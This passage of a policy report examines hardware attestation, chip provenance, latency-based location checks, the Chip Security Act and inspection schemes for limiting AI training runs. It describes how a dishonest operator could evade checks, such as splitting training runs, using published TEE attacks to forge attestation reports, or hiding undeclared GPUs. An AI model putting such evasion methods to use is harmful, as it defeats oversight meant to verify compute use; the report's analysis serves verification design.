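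The scenarios describe what could go wrong but don't show how often it happens. As of February 2024, the public list of known vulnerabilities had only 131 hardware entries, though it was gaining more than 25,000 entries of all kinds each year. Mell and Bojanova suggest that chip designers may find many flaws before release, but that companies may also be reluctant to admit to flaws they can't fix. A lack of published hardware flaws is therefore only weak evidence that an accelerator has none.

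### Recent work on where chips come from

Checking a finished server can't fill all of these gaps, so NIST has also been working on tracing chips through their manufacture. At an April 2025 NIST workshop for chip companies, government agencies and academics, industry participants made traceability their top goal. NIST's *Agenda Presentations* (2025) also lists a talk on section 5949 of the 2023 defense authorization act. That section restricts federal purchases of electronics containing chips from certain Chinese manufacturers, so agencies need to know who made the chips in order to apply it.

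Large buyers joined a second workshop in January 2026. Google and Microsoft argued that cloud companies must verify that their hardware is authentic but can't do it alone, according to NIST's *Chip Traceability Viewpoint* (2026). IBM presented a way to detect malicious tampering during fabrication without destroying the chip. This could catch tampering that delivery checks can't, but a buyer would need the manufacturer to share data from the production line. AMD and Intel took part in a panel, but NIST's *Semiconductor Traceability and Provenance Workshop* lists no speaker from NVIDIA.

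*Semiconductor Supply Chain & Traceability Effort at NIST* (Lightman, Amberiadis and Rekhi, 2026) reported that the companies agreed the problem was too large for any one of them, but few wanted to replace their own tracking systems with a universal one. They were willing to agree on common terms and formats, but not to reveal data that gave them a competitive advantage. They also didn't agree on who should pay.

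The problem is becoming harder because modern chips often combine smaller pieces, called *chiplets*, from several companies. AI accelerators usually put processor chips and stacks of memory in one package, so tracing the package to the company named on it isn't enough.

The group of cloud and chip companies aimed to agree within six months on the minimum data for each chip's record, then test the idea and estimate its cost. In May 2026, Lightman and colleagues expected NIST to start a prototype within a couple of months and probably hold a workshop on its progress in spring 2027.

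NIST has finished a more general framework, IR 8536, which Pease, Wallace and colleagues (2026) published in September as *Supply Chain Traceability Principles*. It lets suppliers keep their existing systems and connect their records through secure digital links. Suppliers can choose which information to disclose, so a chip buyer could verify part of a product's history without seeing trade secrets. Sample code was still under review when NIST announced the final version in *Finalized Manufacturing Supply Chain Traceability Meta-Framework*.

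Linked records could eventually connect a finished accelerator server to the companies that made and assembled its chips. The links could reveal later changes to a record, but they couldn't show that the supplier's original entry was true.

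## Tie a server to a location or a permitted use

Attestation shows which firmware a server runs, but some rules depend on where the server is. A hospital may have to keep patient records in one country, and a chip maker may have to show that its accelerators haven't gone to a country that export rules exclude. NIST's method attaches a label to the server. Recent proposals for exported AI chips also measure how quickly a chip answers a message.

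### How an asset tag works

NIST developed its method for companies that rent cloud servers. Bartock, Scarfone and Feldman (2016) explain that some countries' laws may require data to stay within national borders, while a cloud provider's servers can be anywhere. In IR 8320, Bartock and colleagues cite GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as an example and warn of substantial penalties for letting data cross such a boundary.

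An *asset tag* is a label that an administrator binds to a server and that appears in its attestation report. The method has four steps:

1. The administrator writes a record of the server's attributes, such as "country: Germany".
2. Software hashes the record and stores the hash in the TPM's permanent memory, where it survives a restart.
3. The TPM includes the hash in its signed report to the attestation service.
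4. The service compares the hash with the record it has for that server. If they match, it passes the tag to the orchestrator, and a customer's job can require the tag just as it can require the "trusted" label.

If someone changed the service's record from Germany to France, its hash would no longer match the one in the TPM. The record should also include the server's identity. Otherwise every server with the tag "country: Germany" would have the same hash, and someone could copy that hash to an unapproved server.

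Tags can record more than location. Bartock and colleagues suggest using them to mark servers that comply with HIPAA, the US health privacy law, or to reserve servers for the finance department. A tag can also record a feature that the orchestrator can't detect by itself, such as support for Intel SGX.

A tag for a permitted use works only if other software enforces it. Suppose an AI company tags some servers "inference only", meaning they may run finished models but not train new ones. The orchestrator would keep jobs marked as training off those servers. But an administrator could start a training program directly or mark a training job as inference, and neither the tag nor the firmware measurements would change. A key broker can enforce the rule more strictly by releasing the key that decrypts the data only if the server has the right tag and has started an approved program.

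### The IR 7904 prototype

NIST first built this system for virtual machines. Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues (2015), in *Trusted Geolocation in the Cloud*, had co-authors from Intel and HyTrust, a cloud security company. The prototype in their report, IR 7904, has three stages, each building on the one before:

| Stage | What it adds |
|---|---|
| 0 | The system measures each server's firmware and hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines) and checks them again periodically |
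| 1 | Virtual machines can start on, or move to, only servers that pass |
| 2 | The servers must also have a permitted location tag |

The second stage matters because cloud software often moves virtual machines between servers to balance the load. Without a rule for these moves, a virtual machine could start in an approved country and be running in an unapproved one an hour later.

The prototype used Intel's Trusted Execution Technology, a form of dynamic measurement. In an article about the draft, Route Fifty (2013), a news site for state and local governments, reported that the method was in limited use and that its complex workflow had to be automated before it could work at scale.

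NIST reused the method in two later projects. SP 1800-19 applied it to a hybrid cloud, in which a company runs virtual machines on both its own servers and a provider's. IR 8320B applied it to containers, with policy rules that can require a location tag before a container starts. Both tag the server, not its accelerators, so the tag would not follow a GPU that someone moved to another server.

### What the tag proves

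Route Fifty quoted a description of the draft in which the system's protocols "confirm the location of the host". This overstates what the protocols do, as a hypothetical example shows.

An operator installs a server in Frankfurt, and an administrator tags it "country: Germany". Six months later the operator ships the server to Singapore and connects it to the same management system through an encrypted link, but nobody changes the tag.

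| Check | In Frankfurt | In Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on the TPM's report | Valid | Valid |
| Random number in the report | Fresh | Fresh |
| Firmware measurements | Match | Match |
| Asset tag | Germany | Germany |
| Should a job for Germany only run here? | Yes | Yes |

The last answer is wrong, even though nobody forged anything and the TPM worked correctly. The report proves that someone with the authority to write tags assigned this one and that the record is intact. It doesn't prove that the tag was right when it was assigned, or that the server is still in Germany. A fresh random number shows that the TPM signed the report recently, but it doesn't show that anyone has recently checked the tag.

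Bartock and colleagues write that attestation helps ensure that tags are genuine, "preventing easy subversion". That claim is fair if the threat is a hacker who edits a record or a scheduling mistake that sends German data to the wrong building, but much less convincing if it is the operator, who can move the server and has the authority to write its tags.

An operator can make tags more reliable by having them expire after, say, 90 days and having an outside auditor visit the server before each renewal. The tag would then be evidence of where the auditor last saw the server. A customer who relies on a tag should ask who wrote it, when, and how they knew where the server was.

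### Measure distance by network delay

GPS signals are weak indoors, and a server's owner can feed the receiver false ones. Timing a message is harder to cheat because nothing travels faster than light.

The verifier needs a computer at a known place, called a *landmark*. The landmark sends the chip a new random number and starts a timer. The chip signs the number and sends it back, and the landmark stops the timer. Call the total time T, the time the chip spends processing p, and the straight-line distance d. The message travels at least d in each direction, so the time it spends traveling, T − p, is at least 2d/c, where c is the speed of light. Rearranging gives a limit on the distance:

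d ≤ c × (T − p) / 2

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds and there is no processing time, the chip is at most 300,000 km/s × 0.010 s / 2 = 1,500 km away. Each additional millisecond adds 150 km to the limit.

This is only an upper limit, and a chip with a slow connection could be much closer. The safe calculation uses the speed of light in a vacuum, because the verifier can't rule out a link faster than optical fiber, such as microwave. Assuming ordinary fiber, where light travels at about two-thirds of that speed, would reduce the limit to about 1,000 km.

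Whether 1,500 km is precise enough depends on how far the landmark is from the place to be ruled out. Mainland China is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply to a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is not in mainland China. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a reply to a landmark there would have to arrive in under a millisecond, including the time to sign it, to rule out China. A verifier can also narrow the area by using several landmarks, because the chip must be where all their circles overlap.

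The server that moved from Frankfurt would fail this kind of test. While it was there, a landmark in the city might have received a reply in 2 milliseconds, which puts the server within 300 km, an area that also includes parts of France. From Singapore, about 10,000 km away, the reply would take at least 67 milliseconds, and perhaps 160 on a real network. A 160-millisecond reply only shows that the server is within 24,000 km, which covers the whole Earth. The verifier could no longer confirm that the server was in Germany, though it wouldn't know where the server was.

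### Processing time and extra delay

The safe value for p is the shortest time in which the chip could possibly sign, or zero if the verifier doesn't know that time. Suppose a chip is 1,350 km away and takes 1 millisecond to sign, so the reply takes 10 milliseconds. A verifier who assumed that signing took 4 milliseconds would calculate a limit of 900 km, even though the chip is farther away than that.

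Extra delay raises the upper limit on the chip's distance, but the limit remains true. If a busy network adds 5 milliseconds, for example, the limit grows by 750 km. An owner can therefore use delay to make a nearby chip seem farther away, but not to make a distant one seem close. The verifier can repeat the test and use the fastest reply, because each reply gives a valid limit if the chip hasn't moved between tests.

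A slow or missing reply doesn't prove that a chip was smuggled. A congested network, a faulty cable or an owner who doesn't want to be located might delay the reply, and a chip that is switched off or working on an isolated network can't reply at all. The verifier needs a rule for these cases, such as a visit within a few days.

### Why the key must stay in the chip

The test locates the device that signs the random number. If an owner can copy a chip's key to a cheap computer in Singapore, that computer can reply to the landmark quickly and with a valid signature while the chip works in China. The key must therefore be bound to the chip, so that the chip never reveals it and no other device has a copy.

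An owner who can't get the key might put a computer near the landmark to forward each message to the distant chip. Forwarding doesn't help, because the message still has to reach the chip and return. The chip also can't sign in advance, because it doesn't yet have the random number.

A key used to locate a GPU should be inside the GPU itself, and ideally the GPU should not work without the part that holds the key. A key in the motherboard's TPM would locate only the TPM, so an owner could leave the motherboard in Singapore and ship the GPUs elsewhere. A separate root-of-trust chip has the same problem if someone can remove it from the accelerator's board. An owner with laboratory equipment might still be able to extract a key from inside the GPU.

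The verifier must also be able to trust the landmark. An owner who controlled it could report that a reply had taken 2 milliseconds when it had taken 100.

### The Chip Security Act

US lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop companies from smuggling advanced AI chips to China. As of December 9, 2026, it is close to becoming law. In July, Congress moved to add it and two other chip measures to the annual defense bill, a move China denounced as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The text of the defense bill, which a House Republican released on December 8, includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The Business Times expected Congress to pass the measures within days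 (2026, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*).

The Act doesn't require measuring delay. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require that exported chips have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or something physical. Periodic inspections and companies' statements about where their chips are would also qualify. The bill's sponsors call these statements "attestations", but they aren't the signed reports that a TPM or GPU produces. The December text may differ in details.

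The March requirement applies when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a chip, so it seems to leave out chips that are already abroad and stay where they are.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the Act, wants every exported chip to be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to" (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). An asset tag like NIST's wouldn't achieve this, because it would still show the approved country after a smuggler had moved the chip.

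### NVIDIA's location software

NVIDIA already has a product that estimates where GPUs are. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a free tool for monitoring GPUs across data centers, which now covers more than 100,000 GPUs. The tool uses server data and communication delays to judge whether GPUs are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

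On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require the tool for neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reported that NVIDIA will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that its products are still there. NVIDIA gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Earlier in November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud providers there must join a monitoring program to qualify as official NVIDIA partners. Being able to withhold partner status would give NVIDIA some leverage over a provider that refused to join.

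Voltgrid News also cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that this kind of location check is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That would usually be enough to identify the country, but not to tell apart two data centers in the same city, or to separate Hong Kong from Shenzhen. It is also far more precise than the delay limit can guarantee on most networks, because proving that a chip was within 32 km would require the message to spend no more than about 0.2 milliseconds traveling. An estimate that precise probably has to assume typical network speeds, and an owner who wanted to mislead the verifier could try to make that assumption false.

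Regulators should therefore ask whether the GPU itself signs the reply that NVIDIA times. If software on the server answers instead, the delay shows only where that software is running. They should also ask what happens when a GPU stops reporting.

### Objections and replies

The chip industry's main objection has been that the technology might not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the Act, replied that NVIDIA staff had told him otherwise in technical discussions, though never in writing. He described their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA didn't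 respond to requests to confirm his account.

The figure of 100,000 GPUs partly supports Foster, because it shows that NVIDIA can monitor many GPUs when their owners cooperate. Smugglers have good reason not to cooperate, and NVIDIA wouldn't say whether the technology could prevent smuggling.

Another concern is the burden on honest customers. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a server company with a Malaysian base, told Martin that customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance. He was still willing to adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval to buy GPUs. His main complaint was about new export license rules, so a reliable location check might make his business easier if the government accepted it as a reason to approve sales.

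Others think the Act is too weak. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that "periodic" inspections needn't be random, so a company with advance notice could move things before the inspectors arrived. It could also borrow GPUs to fill the gaps in its racks, although inspectors could catch this by checking each GPU's identity with a signed challenge. Rehman also thinks a year is too long to wait for the requirement. The Commerce Department could address both criticisms without a change in the law, because the year is a maximum and the quoted wording doesn't prevent surprise visits.

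Foster plans to go further with a bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced GPU. The system would verify the license before the GPU could connect. This would deal with owners who ignore location checks, because their GPUs would stop being useful. But an attacker who stole the key for signing licenses could authorize smuggled GPUs, and an outage in the licensing service might stop legitimate ones.

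A GPU can stay in an approved data center in Malaysia while a customer in China uses it over the internet, so even a perfect location check leaves a large gap. The Commerce Department issued rules on such remote access in November 2026, and the defense bill would require the department to impose a license requirement. To enforce either, inspectors need to know who is renting the GPU, which neither a location tag nor a delay test shows.

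## Judge the evidence when the owner may be the adversary

NIST's guidance mostly helps people who want a server to be intact. An honest owner and a customer who rents a GPU both want to know if someone has altered its firmware. A regulator or treaty inspector has a harder job, because the owner may have altered the firmware and may want the evidence to look normal.

Suppose two countries agree to limit the training of large AI models, and each sends inspectors to the other's data centers. (The agreement is invented.) The inspectors would like to use the measurements, keys and certificates that AI servers already have. But these depend on four assumptions in NIST's texts, all of which are safer with an honest owner:

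| Assumption | Where it appears | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| The owner authorizes updates | Regenscheid, section 3.5 | Authorization is "typically rooted in the device or system owner" |
| Someone protects the machine physically | Regenscheid, section 3.5.3 | Physical measures are "essential" but "beyond the scope of this document" |
| The vendor of the root of trust is trustworthy | Regenscheid, section 3.3 | Ensuring this is "on the vendor which provides the Root of Trust" |
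| A good boot state is what matters | Bartock and colleagues, section 3 | Validation comes "before the platform launches or before data or workloads are accessed" |

### The owner authorizes updates

An owner's power to authorize updates helps keep hackers out, but a dishonest owner can also use it to mislead an inspector without forging anything.

The owner might discover a flaw in the GPUs' firmware that reveals their attestation keys. With DICE-style keys, a firmware fix could make the exposed keys useless, but the manufacturer can't fix a flaw it doesn't know about, and this owner has no reason to report it. Even after a fix comes out, the owner can delay installing it. The owner could also install approved firmware the day before an inspection and return to an older version the day after, unless the rollback minimum prevents it. Inspectors could make switching back riskier by asking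 for signed reports at unpredictable times.

The owner controls other evidence too. Regenscheid expects some customers to want to "prevent the exfiltration of log data" and lets administrators decide which firmware versions a device may restore after an attack. A bank has good reasons to want both powers, but an inspector might need the logs that the owner withholds.

An agreement could take some of this authority away from the owner. With Caliptra, for example, a joint inspection body could in principle hold the key for the owner's signature, but it could then delay an urgent security fix. A less intrusive rule would let the owner install any version on an agreed list but require a signed report to the inspectors before and after each update.

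### Someone protects the machine physically

Regenscheid warns that controls that rely on a person being at the machine may not suit places that "lack strong physical security". A data center under suspicion probably has excellent physical security, but its guards work for the owner and keep inspectors out.

IR 8320 is more optimistic about hardware. Bartock and colleagues write in its introduction that a hardware foundation can make other protections more trustworthy "even when there is a lack of physical security". Attacks on trusted execution environments (TEEs) since 2025 have made that hard to believe when the attacker owns the building. They affect Intel's SGX and two TEEs that isolate a whole virtual machine, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP.

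| Attack | Public by | Access needed | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | October 2025 | Physical | Secrecy of data and attestation keys in Intel SGX |
| Battering RAM | October 2025 | Physical | Secrecy and integrity of memory in Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Physical, plus control of the operating system | Secrecy of keys in Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, including attestation keys |
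| DDRop | September 2026 | Physical, plus control of the server | Assurance that protected memory is up to date, on Intel and AMD; truth of attestation reports on Intel TDX |
| Skyfall | November 2026 | Control of the host's software | Secrecy of data in AMD SEV-SNP |
| Mior | November 2026 | Control of the host's software | Secrecy and integrity of memory in AMD SEV-SNP; truth of attestation reports |

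A server's owner has every kind of access in the table. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack that can forge the evidence that a TDX virtual machine is trustworthy. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) confirms that the attacker needs both control of the server and physical access. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), a rogue cloud host can use Mior to forge attestation reports. Mior is in some ways more worrying than DDRop, because locking and sealing the server would not have stopped it. Even if AMD can fix such a flaw with new firmware, the owner decides when to install it.

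TEE.fail also defeated GPU attestation, although the stolen keys came from the host processor, not the GPU. The customer relies on the host's report to show that a trustworthy driver is connected to the GPU. The researchers told SecurityWeek (*New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*) that an owner with the host's attestation key can sign a report for a protected virtual machine that doesn't exist, then run the AI job without a TEE. DDRop and Mior can also produce false reports about the host, so they probably threaten GPU attestation in the same way.

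Intel and AMD responded to the 2025 attacks by saying that their products aren't designed to resist someone with physical access. Intel (2025) decided not to issue a CVE, the public identifier for a vulnerability, for WireTap and Battering RAM because it had stated the limits of its memory encryption in 2021. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that position for the later attack of that name. Intel offers an extra integrity setting on some newer processors that can help against Battering RAM, but TEE.fail also works on those processors.

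AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, probably a response to Battering RAM, also rules out a fix. But AMD has made at least one exception, issuing updates against a different physical attack as an extra precaution. *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists these updates, from December 2025, and gives a "Platform Info Bit" for each, presumably so that a verifier can tell from a report whether a server has the fix.

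In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) rejected the companies' defense, writing that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Rob Stubbs, commenting on the post, replied that TEEs still protect data from malicious software on the same machine, and that resisting every physical attack would require the kind of anti-tamper casing found on dedicated key-storage devices.

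Which of them is right depends on who is relying on the TEE. Intel advises relying parties to consider how well the platform is physically protected, and suggests that cloud companies use certificates to show which platforms they control. This works for a customer who trusts a large cloud company to guard its buildings, but an inspector would learn only that the server is in the suspect's building.

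### The vendor of the root of trust is trustworthy

According to Regenscheid, confidence in a root of trust should come from analyzing how attackers could reach it and how well the vendor has protected it. Rival governments would each want to do that analysis themselves. But much of the H100's firmware is secret, and in an OCP S.A.F.E. review the manufacturer decides whether to publish the results.

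An American inspector in a foreign data center might reasonably trust NVIDIA's certificates more than the owner's word. The host government might worry that NVIDIA, under pressure from Washington, could use its signing keys to install firmware that copies secrets or disables the GPUs. In an American data center, a foreign inspector would worry instead that NVIDIA could certify a false identity, or sign firmware that always reports the expected measurements, and every signature would be valid. Using Chinese accelerators and keys would only swap the two sides' worries.

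Running the verifier locally doesn't solve this problem, because the certificates and reference values still come from NVIDIA. A second certificate from another government wouldn't solve it either if the GPU selected which measurements to report. An inspector needs some evidence that doesn't pass through hardware the other side could secretly control.

### A good boot state is what matters

Bartock and colleagues write that measurements can serve as "cryptographic proof for compliance audits". This is true for rules about firmware or settings, but not for most rules about AI training, as the invented agreement shows.

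Suppose the agreement limits any one training run to 10^25 operations (individual calculations). Companies A and B each have 1,000 identical servers with eight GPUs in each, and each GPU averages 10^15 operations per second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so each company can do 8,000 × 10^15 × 86,400, or about 6.9 × 10^23, operations a day.

Company A trains five models, one after another, for ten days each. Company B trains a single model for 50 days, but every ten days it saves the weights, restarts its servers and continues.

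| Evidence | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware and operating system measurements | Match | Match |
| Hash of the training program | Approved | Approved |
| Restarts | Every ten days | Every ten days |
| Total operations | 3.5 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| Largest training run | 6.9 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| Within the limit? | Yes | No |

The servers' attestation reports don't show the size of the largest run. An electricity meter wouldn't show it either, because both companies do the same amount of work.

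The two companies differ in where they start each ten-day period. Company A always starts from new random weights, while B continues four times from weights it saved earlier. A training program could record a hash of its starting weights, but B would have to run that program honestly, and the inspector would have to know that B had no other way to train.

### What else an inspector needs

Attestation covers only the machines that take part. Suppose B has bought 10,000 GPUs but declares only 8,000. All 8,000 could pass every check while the other 2,000, running at the same speed, reached the limit of 10^25 operations in 58 days. The inspector therefore needs a count of all the chips B has, including any it hasn't declared.

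Ruiloba Portilla describes one proposal to track random samples of chips from the factory until their destruction. If the manufacturer supplied a list of the 10,000 GPUs it had sold to B, an inspector could choose 20 at random and ask to see them. If 2,000 were missing, the chance that B could produce all 20 would be 0.8^20, or about 1%. This test requires a complete sales list, and it can't find GPUs that B bought secretly through another company. Tracking is also difficult to apply to chips sold before it began.

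The inspector has to identify each GPU as well as count it. A signed challenge can identify a GPU if the inspector trusts the vendor's certificate. GPUs of the same model differ slightly in how quickly their parts reach memory, so timing might help recognize a particular chip without a vendor's key. The inspector would have to run the timing test, because an owner could make up the results.

A remote report might also come from the wrong machine. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden studied attested TLS, which combines attestation with ordinary internet encryption. They found that an attacker could divert a connection so that the user checks a genuine server but sends data to a malicious one. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reported that none of the seven methods the researchers tested for tying the evidence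 to the connection prevented this. The affected products include Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp. Similarly, if an inspector asked to examine a suspicious server remotely, the owner might arrange for a clean one to reply. Measuring network delay, as in location checks, limits how far away the other server can be but can't rule out one in the next rack. During a visit, the inspector could connect equipment directly to the chosen server.

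Finding undeclared data centers requires other kinds of evidence. Inspectors could use satellite images, equipment suppliers' records, whistleblower reports or visits during construction. Ruiloba Portilla gives a weakness for each: a data center may be underground or look like another kind of building, suppliers can forge documents, a state can suppress whistleblowers, and visits during construction can't cover data centers that are already built. None of this evidence depends on the owner's chips reporting accurately, so it is useful even if attestation fails completely.

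### Records of training

Workload certificates would show whether a chip that started up correctly was then used for a lawful training run. In one protocol that Ruiloba Portilla describes, a chip hashes the model's weights at random moments during training, signs the hashes and adds them to a log. Later, the company hands over a *transcript* of the training, and a verifier repeats parts of the training to check that the resulting weights match the logged hashes. The log can also show which chips trained the model.

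Each party first has to accept the program that makes the records. An outside auditor could read its source code and sign its hash. Several company employees could do the same, but an inspector who suspects the company has little reason to accept their signatures alone. Software, possibly an AI agent, could also review the code inside a TEE without revealing it to the other side.

The company's own servers could then make the records inside TEEs. This would cover all the work, but a successful attack on the host's TEE could make the whole record false. The alternative is to let ordinary servers make the records and check a sample on a separate cluster:

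1. The company logs each short segment of training, with hashes of the code, data, starting weights and resulting weights.
2. It combines the entries in a hash tree, like the one in an LMS signing key, and gives the inspector the top hash. It can't change an entry later without changing that hash.
3. The inspector chooses entries at random.
4. The trusted cluster repeats those segments and compares the resulting weights with the log.

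If a share f of the entries is false and the inspector checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false entry is about 1 − (1 − f)^n.

| False entries | Chance of finding one in 300 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 29,956 |

Random checks work well if a company has invented a large part of its log. But if Company B logged a segment every ten minutes, its 50 days of training would produce 7,200 entries. To pretend that it had trained five separate models, it would need to falsify only the four entries where a new model supposedly started from random weights. In 300 random checks, the inspector would have about a 15% chance of finding one of them. The inspector should therefore check the first segment of every run and sample the rest. The agreement should also say how a company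 chooses its random starting weights, so that it can't pass off saved weights as random ones.

Small differences between chips can make repeated training give slightly different results, so the comparison needs some tolerance, which a dishonest company could exploit. Ruiloba Portilla also lists attacks that use synthetic data or malicious code to make a false record look reproducible, and warns that the known defenses may not stop new attacks. The method is also incompatible with *online learning*, in which a model learns from new data as it arrives.

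The main advantage of sampling is that inspectors can concentrate on protecting a small cluster instead of every server in the data center. Both countries could guard it and agree on its hardware. But that cluster would receive valuable weights and training data, so the company would need just as much assurance that the inspectors couldn't copy them. Ruiloba Portilla leaves open whether anyone can build and run a neutral data center for such sensitive work.

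The company may also not want inspectors to read the log. An approved program could analyze it inside a TEE and release only the answer to an agreed question, such as how large the biggest run was. For company A, the inspector would see 6.9 × 10^24 and nothing about the data or model design.

Few standards cover any of this. In fall 2025, Ruiloba Portilla collected 84 security standards and specifications and classed only 12 of them (14%) as applicable to GPUs. This probably overstates the gap, because another 47 apply to any accelerator. AI tools did the searching and rating, with a human check, so the exact percentages aren't very reliable. More usefully, the survey found that none of the 84 defined a format for tamper-evident activity logs made in a TEE or specified how many samples an inspector should check. Only one dealt mainly with protecting software while it runs.

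### Monitoring the network

An inspector could also check the company's account by copying some of the data that passes between chips or servers. Both sides would examine and approve the recording device, or *tap*, and the inspector would compare its recordings with the log. A tap can work even if the GPUs' attestation keys have leaked, and the inspector could add it to existing servers.

In the example, a tap on the storage network might show that B loaded a large file every time it supposedly started a new model. Company A could generate its random weights on the servers, so it wouldn't need such a file. But B could hide the file among training data, so the inspector might still have to repeat part of the run.

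The amount of data is a serious obstacle. The eight GPUs in a DGX B300 can exchange 14.4 TB per second through their switches, so recording one server for a day at that rate would take about 1.2 million TB of storage. The tap would have to keep short random samples or analyze the data as it passed. It would also need access to NVIDIA's own connections inside the server, which may require NVIDIA to redesign hardware. Taps on the ordinary network between servers would be easier to install, but they would miss work that stayed within one server.

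Encryption and taps are both useful safeguards, but they can conflict. If Blackwell GPUs encrypt their NVLink traffic, the inspector can't read what a tap records. The company could give the keys to an approved program in the tap, but that would make the tap a good target for spies, and the inspector would need a trusted test to detect false keys.

Sensors for power, heat or radio emissions avoid the encryption problem. They can roughly check how much work the chips did and may distinguish training from running a finished model, but they can't tell A's five permitted models from B's forbidden one.

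### Sealed and locked servers

A *tamper-evident* enclosure shows afterward that someone has opened it. Making an enclosure *tamper-proof*, so that nobody can open it, is much harder when the owner has time and a laboratory. Seals and cameras wouldn't detect Mior, but they could let inspectors notice the kind of access that TEE.fail and DDRop require, provided the owner couldn't replace the seal or feed the camera an old recording.

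Seals would take a lot of work to maintain because servers need repairs. An operator with 1,000 servers might open almost five a week just to replace GPUs. An inspector would have to attend each repair or examine a recording of it, then check the new GPU and replace the seal. Keeping a small trusted cluster under seal would take far less work than sealing every production server.

Some proposals go further and would have a chip or server block forbidden work. This could cover undeclared machines, because a locked GPU would still block that work in a secret data center. It would also give someone the power to decide which work is forbidden. Ruiloba Portilla lists concerns about hostile use of such controls and the concentration of power, and major technical problems with making the chips tamper-proof.

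NVIDIA opposes controls that could disable its GPUs without the user's knowledge and consent. It calls built-in backdoors and kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and warns that they would damage trust in American technology. An attacker who stole the controlling key could indeed stop many GPUs at once. A foreign customer might also fear that the US government would use the key in a political dispute.

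This objection is much weaker against a feature that only produces reports, especially if the owner knows about it and decides when to send them. NVIDIA's existing attestation is closer to that kind of feature. But reporting is hard to separate completely from disabling the GPU, because NVIDIA also signs the GPU's firmware. If it can replace reporting firmware with firmware that disables the GPU, the owner has to trust its promise to do only reporting. Requiring the owner's signature on each update, as in Caliptra, would let the owner refuse such a change, but it would also let a dishonest owner refuse an update that the inspectors wanted.

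### Roots of trust that both sides can inspect

Open designs could reduce the need to trust one vendor. Experts from both countries can read the code of Caliptra or OpenTitan, for example, and OpenPRoT is publishing a specification for a whole platform's root of trust. The two sides could agree on one version, build its firmware independently and check that their hashes match.

Confirming that the parties had the same firmware would not show that the finished chip followed the published design. To check the hardware, the parties could take apart a random sample of chips from a batch in a laboratory and use the rest. If 5% of a large batch had a malicious change that the laboratory could recognize, examining 60 chips would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. A single altered chip would probably go undetected. The factory and everyone who handled the chips afterward would also need supervision.

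An open root of trust also wouldn't reveal what the rest of a secret GPU was doing. It could be more useful in a separate tap or in the small cluster that repeats training segments, where both sides could inspect all the important parts. Each country might add its own root of trust and accept a result only if both confirmed it. A false result would then be accepted only if both failed, but an honest result could be blocked if either one had a fault or was deliberately made to withhold approval.

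### Checks that existing features can support

Many useful checks don't require evidence that would withstand a hostile government. A bank might want to know that its cloud provider is running the model the bank approved rather than a cheaper one. The provider would save a little money by cheating but could lose the contract and its reputation if an employee or another customer exposed it. Current attestation can support this check if the measured software includes the model and the program that serves it.

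Ruiloba Portilla suggests that importers of American chips could also use attestation to support their statements to the US government about how they will use the chips. For example, an importer could run, inside a TEE, an approved program that serves one model and records its activity. This would be good evidence about the declared GPUs if the importer cooperated and someone else guarded the data center. The government could ask for this evidence along with sales records and site visits, without requiring a new control in every GPU.

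Existing security features may not be enough to protect an American AI company's own model in a foreign data center. A local operator could make a lot of money from stolen weights, and both the operator and the host government could have physical access to the servers. Ruiloba Portilla warns that commercial versions of these features are not usually designed for a well-resourced attacker with that access. The AI company would need its own guards or an independent company to control the building. If it can't arrange either, it should keep its most valuable weights elsewhere.

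Ruiloba Portilla proposes starting with host processors, where TEEs and logs are more mature, and adding GPUs later. This would help establish who runs the verifier and what happens after a failed check. But customers can already use NVIDIA's attestation for low-risk commercial checks, without waiting for new GPU standards. An export regulator could start the same way, but should add unannounced visits if an importer would gain enough from cheating to attack its own servers.
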